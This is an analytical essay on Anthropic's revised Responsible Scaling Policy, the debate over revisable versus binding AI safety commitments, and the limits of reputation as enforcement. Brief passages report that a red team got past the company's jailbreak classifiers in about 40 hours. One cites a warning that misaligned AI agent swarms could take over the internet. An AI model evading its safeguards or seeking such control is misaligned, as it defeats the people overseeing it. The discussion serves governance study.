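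A closer reading made them more positive. They liked that Risk Reports cover internal models and explain decisions to proceed, which no other frontier company did in a structured way. They also preferred the Roadmap's concrete goals to an ASL-4 standard that nobody had defined. Their main argument is that dropping the promise and saying why was better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

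That argument is convincing if Anthropic was never going to pause. But in all three cases the company decides for itself. Anthropic is tempted to understate marginal risk because it judges whether its own escape clause applies, and an outside body could have made that judgement instead. Williams and Freund recognise a similar weakness in version 3.0, where they say Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

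### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic has revised version 3 four times. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives these changes.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefined the automated research threshold; made clear that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the trustees request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for them |
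| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; refined the rules for updates between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the research threshold; required full Risk Reports to go to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received them; required Anthropic to disclose each redaction; let reports describe the position up to 30 days before publication; let several reviewers share a review |

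The May revision seems to have raised the weapons threshold. Before, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a capable team make a weapon far deadlier than past ones. Now the model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model could help a team a great deal without being able to do that. Anthropic says the new wording reflects the threat more accurately.

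Anthropic has had even more trouble with the research threshold, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company now crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by about 81, the equivalent of two normal years' growth. Since July, AI tools that greatly speed up research do not count under the second test if other sources of progress slow down enough to cancel the effect. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

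On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the announcement, which Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner says both statements can be true.

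Under the old policy, a model that crossed a similar threshold without the required safeguards would have triggered the promise to pause, subject to the escape clause. Version 3.4 has no such general rule, so the pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported in November was voluntary unless one of the conditions about competitors applied. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable", but argues for slowing it down.

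Outside review has gone further than version 3.0 required. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the first Risk Report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the danger from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

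These reviews weaken the charge that Anthropic alone judges its own work, but readers still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose the redactions.

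Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to doubt the Risk Reports, because Anthropic is disclosing a lot that it did not have to, some of it "rather alarming".

When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026, it had not yet written the November pause into the policy. The Roadmap lists its next planned steps. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on government support for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have employee-like access inside an AI company. By 15 January 2027 it plans to release a framework on the pace of AI development, because it now thinks rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough without rules about the speed of research. If it decides not to publish the framework, it has promised to explain why.

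## Why might rigid commitments fail when the technology changes?

Karnofsky pushed for Anthropic's rewrite of its policy for about a year, and he explains why in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Unlike many people who accepted the change, he did not regret it, because he thought the old policy had design flaws that would get worse as models improved. He is defending his own work, and one commenter pointed out that he has a financial interest in Anthropic. But he has also seen from the inside how a rigid policy works, which few other writers on the subject have. His essay makes five separate arguments, some of which apply much more broadly than others.

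### Rules written too early

Anyone who writes a rule for future models has to guess what will make them dangerous or safe. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, the legal scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that the authorities once worried that train passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the pressure vessels, which exploded.

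Karnofsky thinks he made this kind of mistake in 2023. He and METR imagined a single risk threshold that a model would cross late enough for the evidence to persuade governments, but before any company had put the world in serious danger. He now describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. He expects companies to spend a long time there, as Anthropic already has with biological risk. He thinks a company that paused at that stage and called on others to follow would seem to be raising a false alarm.

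The necessary safeguards were also hard to foresee. Most people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached the higher thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of models reaching them within two years. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, concluded that the highest of its five security levels was not yet possible. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier companies were between levels 2 and 3. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could meet the target in time only by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar.

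One critic, commenting on the essay, says they had told Anthropic's staff all along that this target was out of reach. If so, the rule was unrealistic when Anthropic wrote it, not made so by later changes in the technology. Karnofsky partly agrees. He had doubted that anyone could protect model weights from states if powerful AI came soon, but he expected companies to object to targets they could not meet. The security target is therefore better evidence of poor drafting than of the dangers of drafting early. Targets can also become more feasible over time. By May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* had set out a first version of requirements for the level that RAND had called impossible, though writing a standard is much easier than meeting it.

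Another commenter instead sees the grey zone as a reason to keep firm limits, because if nobody can measure the risk, no developer knows which models are safe. The old policy's precautionary default worked for ASL-3, where the safeguards were manageable, but it would have been much harder to defend at the next level, where the same ambiguous evidence could have led to a pause lasting years.

The value of a pause also changes over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a rule written in 2023 that fixed the date of a pause could easily have wasted it. An if-then commitment avoids that particular problem because it ties the pause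 to what models can do.

### Thresholds that are costly to cross

Under the old policy, Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and finding that it had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have meant a pause. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and wanted to be rid of it. He expects it to be easier to write an honest Risk Report when no conclusion would require the company to stop.

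This problem is worse in the grey zone, where the evidence is ambiguous. A reasonable person could defend either answer, so convenience has more influence on the assessor than it would if the convenient answer were obviously wrong.

Events since the rewrite fit this account, but they are suggestive evidence at best. Anthropic did not announce that it had met the research threshold until November, when meeting it no longer created a general duty to pause. Two other factors could also explain the timing: its models had improved a great deal since February, and a company that is selling shares has legal reasons not to hide important facts from investors.

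A commenter on the essay replied that if the prospect of a pause distorts a company's view of the risk, the company should not be governing itself. Removing the commitment to pause leaves the company with commercial reasons to play down danger, and also frees it to release the model. Karnofsky answered that he meant psychological pressure, like reluctance to admit a mistake, and not pressure from executives. That may well be true of Anthropic's staff, but an assessor who would not be affected by a pause would feel less of that pressure. The distortion is therefore a reason to have someone else judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. Making the consequences rise in small steps would also help, because no single finding would affect the company so much.

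However, independent judges are hard to find. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees have friends in the small world of AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to review the company.

### Keeping to the letter of a rule

When staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording but neglect its purpose. Karnofsky calls this "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it found some minor examples of requirements that worked poorly in practice. Some tests finished three days late because staff were improving them, so meeting the deadline would have meant worse tests. The policy also required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but the company had no reliable way to calculate one.

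Of the two larger projects Karnofsky compares, he counts one as a partial success. It made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. The project needed work from many teams that had other priorities. Engineers had to build classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partner companies used the same filters. Everyone knew that the policy required the result and that the leadership wanted it. Karnofsky thinks that otherwise only some teams would have made it a priority, and the protection would have been weak. He is still unsure whether the project was worth the effort.

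Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. One estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model in about ten hours, but the example behind that figure involved a chemical weapon, and the safeguards covered only biological weapons at the time. A member of the team that produced the example replied that the team had later broken through the biological filters too, in roughly 40 hours of work. The team reported the weakness, which has since been fixed.

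Results were more mixed for information security. Some staff believed that the ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the model weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind. He thinks the company could probably have met that one without limiting how fast data can leave its network, which was one of its main security projects. He worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many duller improvements that would have protected the company more broadly.

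Later work gives some support to that worry. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that, unlike a model's weights, the techniques used to build it are not stored in a single file, and a thief can learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge a rival needs to build a similar model.

Karnofsky concludes that a good target is ambitious, achievable and clearly worth the effort. He says he runs a faster 5K when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record. The Roadmap goal of matching the bug bounty fits his description. When Anthropic set the goal, it had only "moderate confidence" that it could reach it, but it did so early by building an automated system.

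But a company that chooses its own achievable goals can also choose easy ones. Another goal on the Roadmap was only to launch some research projects, which Anthropic had done by early April. Staff can also meet the wording of a voluntary goal without serving its purpose, so this problem is not limited to binding rules. The confusion over ASL-3 security came from vague wording, which a more precise rule could have fixed as well as a looser one.

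### Backlash

Karnofsky wants safety policies to achieve as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He worries that a rule that burdens companies heavily and achieves little will turn people against safety work in general, and says he does not value business goals for their own sake. He expects a company that made a promise only to look good to drop it as soon as keeping it becomes burdensome. He also expects most of the public to find such a promise unreasonable once they understand what it would require, so that people who work on safety lose credibility. He allows that things might be different if the public strongly favoured treating AI like nuclear power.

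The claim that rigid commitments fail when the technology changes is mostly a prediction, but European law offers a partial example. Although the EU's AI Act is binding law, the European Commission announced that it would revise the Act before it had fully come into force. The Regulatory Review reports that political commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision.

Loosening a rule can cause a backlash too. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the company had bound itself to the policy, and regards the rewrite as a broken promise. Karnofsky accepts that such complaints are probably partly true, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what.

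His prediction about insincere companies also assumes that they can drop their promises. Companies that would abandon a good rule under pressure are the ones that most need it to be permanent. If the rule is bad, making it permanent would only prolong the resentment.

### The argument from rivals

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because a careful developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe. A pause would have that effect only if it added more risk elsewhere than it removed at the company that paused.

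Suppose, using invented numbers, that over the next few years a careful company's work carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and its rivals' work carries 6%, for a total of roughly 8%. If the careful company stops, its 2 points disappear, but half of its work moves to rivals, along with the customers, investors and researchers. Rivals are three times as dangerous for the same amount of work, so this adds 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3 points. Losing the company's safety research adds another 0.5, so the total rises from 8% to 9.5%.

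In general, if the company's own risk is r, a share s of its work moves to rivals, and rivals are k times as dangerous, the pause changes total risk by

−r + skr + L − F,

where L is the risk added by the lost safety research and F is the reduction in risk if the pause leads rivals to slow down. If it makes them speed up, F is negative. The table keeps r at 2 and L at 0.5.

| Share of work that moves (s) | Danger of rivals' work (k) | Reduction from rivals slowing down (F) | Total risk after the pause (8% before) |
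|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 times | 0 | 9.5% |
| One quarter | 3 times | 0 | 8% |
| One half | The same | 0 | 7.5% |
| One half | 3 times | 2 points | 7.5% |

Without L and F, the pause backfires only if s × k is greater than 1, where s is the share of the work that moves to rivals and k is how dangerous they are relative to the company that pauses. If rivals are three times as dangerous, more than a third of the work has to move. If they are no more dangerous, moving the work cannot raise the total danger. The argument therefore requires the company to be much safer than its rivals, which every developer can believe about itself.

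Karnofsky thinks that if one AI company paused, some companies close behind the leaders would see an opportunity, and that the pause would help them hire and raise money. He also thinks a company that is winning has more credibility when it calls for everyone to slow down.

Rivals might instead ease off when Anthropic does. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. In the first row of the table, rivals would have to cut their original 6 points by more than a quarter for the pause to reduce total risk.

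Another objection is that these calculations start too late, because a credible promise to pause could have kept the race from becoming so intense. One commenter compares such a promise to the threat of nuclear retaliation, which is meant to prevent an attack even though carrying it out afterwards would help nobody. But an unconditional promise to stop gives rivals nothing to fear, so the objection better supports a promise that depends on what rivals do.

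Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic decided in November 2026 to put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors evidently did not expect its business to move to rivals. But this is a small test, because share prices move for many reasons and six weeks is much shorter than the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared.

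Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Anthropic would therefore decide what counts as satisfactory.

If a rule binds every developer, none of them can ignore the rule and take over the work. In the example, s falls to zero, L probably shrinks, and pausing removes most of the 2 points. A national law wouldn't bind foreign developers, so s would fall by less. Amodei divides his own proposals in a similar way. Anthropic committed on its own to letting in embedded evaluators, but he says limits on the pace of progress need coordination, both among companies in democratic countries and between governments worldwide.

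### Adaptive regulation

Legal and policy scholars have made a broader case for rules that change. Reuel and Undheim use the example of the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its risk categories did not fit general-purpose models, so legislators had to add a clause for them partway through the legislative process. If those models had become widely used only after the Act became law, it might have done little to regulate them.

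They also criticise the Act for using computing power as the test of whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The line is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. Better algorithms could produce equally capable models with less computing, and developers may be tempted to stop just short of the line. Reuel and Undheim wanted the law to say when legislators should revisit the test. (The Act as adopted does let the Commission amend the figure.)

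Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to act despite uncertainty, gather evidence continuously and revise the rules as they learn. They compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up. Their approach is difficult in practice because rules are hard to agree on and institutions tend to leave them alone afterwards.

Under these proposals, a public body rather than the company decides when to change the rule, and companies have to obey the current version until it does. The regulator doesn't lose revenue when it makes a standard stricter. But Reuel and Undheim warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and they note that most of the expertise on generative AI is inside the industry. A regulator that depends on companies for its facts may end up revising the rules much as the companies would have.

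Karnofsky is closer to these scholars than his defence of flexibility might suggest. He agrees with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies". If governments asked him for a law, he would propose something like the American drug approval system, in which developers must make the case that the risk is low but have some freedom in how they make it.

### Which rules the arguments count against

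The table considers a rule that an outside body sets and enforces for every company in its jurisdiction.

| Problem | Would such a rule have it? | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The author doesn't know the facts yet | Yes | Fixing the result and leaving the methods open to revision |
| A costly threshold distorts judgement | Less, if outsiders judge the threshold | Independent assessors; consequences that rise in steps |
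| Staff work to the letter | Yes, and so would a voluntary goal | Clear targets that staff think are worthwhile |
| Backlash | Yes, since legislatures can repeal laws | Costs in proportion to the risk |
| Rivals take over the work | Only from developers outside its jurisdiction | Wider agreements; promises that depend on what rivals do |

Ignorance of the future is the most general of these problems, and it is also why a ceiling becomes outdated in the delegation example. It is most serious for detailed rules. A list of approved security tools may be out of date within a year, while a duty to keep dangerous models away from thieves could last for decades. But a broad duty is more open to interpretation, so it matters more who decides whether a company has met it. If the company decides, the pressure that Karnofsky felt at the higher thresholds will affect that judgement too.

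## Do revisable commitments rest on anything but reputation?

A company that can rewrite its promises will keep one for as long as its leaders want to do what they promised. Once they want something else, they can change the wording. On this view, a revisable commitment is only a forecast of what those leaders will prefer later, and it adds nothing to those preferences. The leaders can make that forecast honestly and still get it wrong.

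### The critics' case

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite, that nobody could have learned from the old policy when Anthropic would actually pause, because the decision ultimately depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. In his example, a LessWrong user asks whether the site will share private messages with third parties, and Habryka points the user to a privacy policy that rules it out. A week later he uses a clause that lets him change the policy, sends the messages to strangers, and tells the angry user that he had only been describing the policy as it stood.

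He aimed the comparison at Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. After a critic complained in 2023 that the RSP did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the passage that set them out, and called such criticism lazy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had been correcting a mistake about where the lines were, and had not claimed that the company would never move them. He added that he had always expected RSPs to work mainly by becoming regulation, which he now thinks extremely unlikely.

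Hubinger's words can be read either way. But he had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause, and he and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, with no exception for changes to the policy. That suggests he expected the commitments to stay roughly as they were. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who sides with Habryka, the market probability was about zero by April 2026.

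Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent", and wants its staff to say "intending" instead of "committed". Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, suggested "committed to under this policy" as a compromise, but Mowshowitz rejected it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post preferred "policy", because publicly adopting a policy means more than stating an intention but does not suggest that the policy can never change. "Policy" accurately describes most of what AI companies publish.

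Andrew Hall's version of the objection applies even if leaders never change their minds. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, he compares Anthropic's constitution for Claude to the rule of Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who favoured religious tolerance and the abolition of torture. Frederick's reforms did not outlast him because his successors did not share his values and no institution obliged them to act on those values. Anthropic could likewise change hands or sell shares to investors with other priorities. The constitution tells Claude to resist illegitimate grabs for power, even by Anthropic, but Hall notes that the company could retrain Claude to think that whatever Anthropic does is ethical.

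### Who relied on the promise

The objection matters more if other people acted on the promise. One critic, Habryka, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Another commenter, aysja, says people chose careers relying on that promise. aysja argues that they expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the link between dangerous capabilities and a pause.

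Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, told Anthropic's staff that the company and its employees had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. He thought the commitments might also have helped attract investors, but could not confirm it.

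Thomas concedes part of this. He expects that some staff did use the policy to brush off critics and agrees it played some role in recruitment, though he thinks a widespread belief that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities mattered more. He says that he and other employees made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He rejects the charge about regulation, arguing that the point of trying out if-then commitments was to make it easier to write them into law. His only comment on investors is that one early funding round came well before the RSP.

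Karnofsky's reply is more sceptical. He says other large projects he has worked on changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed that only the details of the RSP would change. He has also seen few specifics about who made important decisions because of the promise.

Habryka gives one fairly specific example. He used to tell people who wanted America to beat China to powerful AI that China would steal the model weights. They answered that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to protecting its weights against states. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how unrealistic that protection was. But a commenter who had many discussions with funders and policy researchers about that level of security, around a year earlier, never heard anyone mention the RSP.

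The size of the effect is even harder to establish, and none of the people debating it here has good data. Habryka estimates that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety went into plans built on evaluations and if-then commitments. Karnofsky replies that the interest in evaluations came first and has other justifications, and someone from METR says that METR hired only a few people away from full-time technical safety work.

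Timing is the clearest part of the complaint. Thomas recalls that staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3 from January 2025. Anthropic then published versions 2.1 and 2.2 with the promise still in them, so for about a year outsiders were relying on a commitment that insiders knew was in doubt. The company may not yet have decided, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement. But a job applicant in the summer of 2025 would still have wanted to know that the commitment might change.

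Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks Anthropic should have kept the promise simply because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says dropping it was right, but he and Mowshowitz still want the company to face consequences. Under contract law, too, a party with good reasons to break a contract usually still owes damages. Karnofsky wants people to ask only whether the new policy is better. Mowshowitz objects that anger at broken promises was how people enforced the old policy, and that Karnofsky treats this anger as one more reason to stop making such promises.

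### How much reputation can enforce

A simple repeated game shows when the fear of losing trust is enough to make a company keep its word. Suppose breaking a promise brings a one-time gain, G. While people trust the company, that trust is worth V to it in each period, for example because it makes hiring easier. The company values a benefit in the next period at a fraction d of the same benefit now. If it breaks the promise, people treat this as a breach with probability q, in which case it loses V in every later period.

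The lost trust is worth dV + d²V + d³V and so on, which adds up to dV/(1 − d). The company therefore keeps its word if

G ≤ q·d·V/(1 − d).

The table uses invented numbers, with V equal to 1 throughout.

| Situation | d | q | Largest gain that reputation can outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long future, and everyone recognises the breach | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| People treat only 3 revisions in 10 as breaches | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
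| Everyone recognises the breach but forgives it after three periods | 0.9 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Each period has only a 0.7 chance of being followed by another | 0.63 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Uncertain future, and 3 revisions in 10 count as breaches | 0.63 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the fourth row, d falls to 0.63 because the company multiplies its ordinary discount factor of 0.9 by the 0.7 chance that there will be a next period. Trust worth 1 per period outweighs a gain of 9 in the first row, but in the last row it would have to be worth nearly 18 per period to outweigh the same gain.

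Reputation can therefore enforce small promises under quite poor conditions. But a promise to pause is not small, because G would include the revenue from the models the company would otherwise release, and perhaps its position in the industry.

Reputation was not enough to make the English Crown keep its word to lenders, according to Hall's history of English public finance, which he takes from the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast. Before 1688 the Crown often changed or violated the terms of its loans, and it continued to do so even though lenders charged it more as a result. The arrangement became stable after Parliament gained control over taxes and loan terms and could credibly threaten to remove the monarch.

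Karnofsky wants people to punish bad revisions and accept good ones, which in the formula means a high q for bad revisions and a low q for good ones. That depends on how well people can tell them apart. Suppose outsiders judge correctly 60% of the time, with d at 0.9. They punish a bad revision with probability 0.6, so the company still makes it if it gains more than 5.4. They also punish 40% of good revisions, so the company abandons a good one that is worth less than 3.6 to it. Better information would deter more bad revisions and fewer good ones, while a general willingness to forgive would help only with the good ones.

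### Where the conditions are weak

Reputation works only if outsiders can see what the company does. They could read the old RSP, but Anthropic itself declared when a model had crossed a threshold, and Williams and Freund note that it had an incentive not to. A company can avoid visibly breaking its promise by never declaring a crossing. Late discovery also weakens the penalty. If people learn of a breach three periods late, the limit on G falls from 9 to 6.6 in the first row of the table, and from 1.7 to 0.4 in the fourth row, where the future is uncertain.

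This condition has improved somewhat. In September 2026 Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making promises about the pace of development verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their job would include reporting incidents and checking whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has since begun working with some embedded evaluators.

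People also have to agree on what counts as a breach. Thomas says the early versions of the RSP had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". Commenters on Mowshowitz's post say critics had warned Anthropic about this, but when someone asked whether any of them had proposed clearer criteria at the time, nobody gave an example.

Even though the February revision was very public, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reversed its commitment. *Time* magazine reported that the company had dropped its central safety pledge, while Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied making "any kind of U-turn". Future breaches may be harder to spot. Chris Painter of METR worries that without binary thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

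The people who notice a breach must also be able to withhold something the company wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, says he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest confidence in the RSP. He had none, so Anthropic could not lose his trust. Recruits, customers and legislators have more to withhold, but many of them also care about other things, such as pay or the quality of the product.

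Mowshowitz thinks the reversal made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another in general. Anthropic bears only part of that harm, so V understates it.

Punishing broken promises also has a drawback, because only companies that made promises can be punished. One reader complained to Mowshowitz that people were angrier with Anthropic for breaking its safety promises than with OpenAI, which in the reader's view laughs at the idea of safety. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known that people would treat loosening it as dishonourable. A company that expects a high q can protect itself by promising little.

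The last condition, a long future, is the weakest in a race the participants expect to end soon. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as badly misaligned as one in a recent incident at OpenAI might be able to take over the whole internet. He hoped to gain only a year or two by slowing down. Leaders who expect the race to end that soon may see little reason to protect their reputation for the 2030s. If they also think whoever leads at the end will have a lasting advantage, G rises as d falls.

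In the extreme case, everyone knows which period is the last. The company then has no reason to keep a promise that goes against its interests in that period, and people who foresee this won't trust it then, whatever it has done before. It therefore has no trust to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Real companies don't know which period will be the last, which is why, with the 0.7 in the example, reputation still gives the company some reason to keep its promises.

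A short horizon could also raise V. If governments are about to decide who may build the most powerful systems, and on what terms, their trust might be worth more to a company in the next two years than it was in the previous ten. That would help only if officials paid attention to which companies had kept their word.

### Forces inside the company

The formula treats a company as a single person, but a policy can also affect how the company's employees deal with one another. Karnofsky thinks most of the old RSP's force came from this internal pressure, because anyone who put a publicly declared goal at risk met resistance and might have to answer to someone senior. He expects the Roadmap to work the same way, and says that missing a goal will embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against the team in performance reviews.

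Karnofsky's best evidence is a report that Anthropic wrote in 2025 to explain why it thought it met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when staff have considered exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how the classifiers work, someone has often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky likes this because it discourages changes that add risk but does not forbid them.

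Employees can also punish the company. One of them wrote in the discussion that if Anthropic hid bad news about its models to avoid regulation, "easily a dozen people" would resign and make it public. Employees see far more than outsiders do, so q may be high for them. But they may also be more inclined to accept the leadership's reasons, and many own shares.

These forces are real and don't depend entirely on the company's reputation with outsiders, but they act mainly on the people who carry out a policy. An engineer who wants to weaken a classifier has to get past the Responsible Scaling Officer, while the chief executive and the board can change what the officer enforces. Internal coordination therefore helps a company do what its leaders want, including when they want to be careful, but does much less to hold them to a promise they no longer believe in.

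After a year of work on version 3, Karnofsky thinks that revising the policy was hard even for people who wanted to do it, and that "we can revise anytime" is a poor description. He would like revision to remain somewhat difficult, though less so than it was for him. One critic replied that he had shown only that the commitments were inconvenient to revise. The difficulty also came from the size of the change and people's attachment to the old policy, and the amendment rule required no waiting period. Anthropic revised version 3 four times in the five months after releasing it.

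### The race to the top

Amodei's main argument for voluntary standards is that they spread. He calls this a "race to the top", meaning the use of competition to push the whole industry towards responsible practices. In his November essay, he says that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect. He grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and presents the race to the top as a powerful way to counteract it.

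In the formula, the race to the top raises V because a company known for good practices hires better people. If recruits value a practice itself, the race may also make that practice worth keeping even if the company never promised to keep it. Amodei is well placed to observe this, but he gives no figures and doesn't name the practices that rivals copied.

Mowshowitz accepts that the mechanism exists and thinks its effects are usually good. He worries that candidates may name a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of what recruits want. His larger objection is that Anthropic's own standards, the "top" of the race, are still "woefully inadequate". He also says the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that hurts its own interests.

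The mechanism depends on the same reliance critics complain about. If people joined Anthropic because of the RSP, some should have been put off when it withdrew the central promise, and rivals should have noticed. Competition for recruits protects a practice only while recruits care about it and can see whether the company still follows it. They can easily see whether a company publishes its research, but not whether it would pause in two years.

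Hall thinks competition could reward firmer promises as well. England prospered after its kings accepted limits, partly because people were more willing to lend to a government that could not easily cheat them. An AI company that accepted real outside checks, such as the independent board he proposes, might attract the best researchers and earn the most trust. If he is right, a company has a selfish reason to give up the power to rewrite its promises. No frontier company had done so when he wrote in January 2026, which may mean the reward is small or nobody has yet tested it.

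### Comparing what companies publish

Karnofsky used to hope that companies would compete over the wording of their policies, and that better wording would lead to better conduct. He now expects a few companies with committed employees to do good work under loosely worded policies, and the others to feel pressure to match the publicly visible parts of that work. He admits that nothing in version 3 forces a Risk Report or a Roadmap to be good. But outsiders can compare two companies' reports, and a thin one will look bad next to a thorough one.

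This kind of comparison avoids some of the weaknesses of promises. A reader can judge a report when it appears, without waiting years to learn whether the company will keep its word, so a short time horizon matters less. Rivals also have the expertise to judge these reports. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay points to Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who publicly criticised how Anthropic had ruled out dangerous research abilities in one of its models.

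But readers need at least two reports to compare, and when Anthropic published its first, no other frontier company was explaining its decisions in such a structured way. The pressure also depends, as Karnofsky says, on how worried people are about AI in general. And a company can publish an excellent account of a danger and still release the model. Comparing reports will show readers which company describes its risks most candidly, but not what any of them would give up to reduce those risks.

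## How have voluntary limits held up when they became costly?

There are few public cases in which keeping a voluntary limit on AI meant losing money, customers or time. Companies kept the limit in some of these cases and dropped it in others. The largest set of promises, which AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards, was comparatively easy to keep, yet many of the companies published little evidence that they had done so.

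### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording of the commitments. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports could not affect a score.

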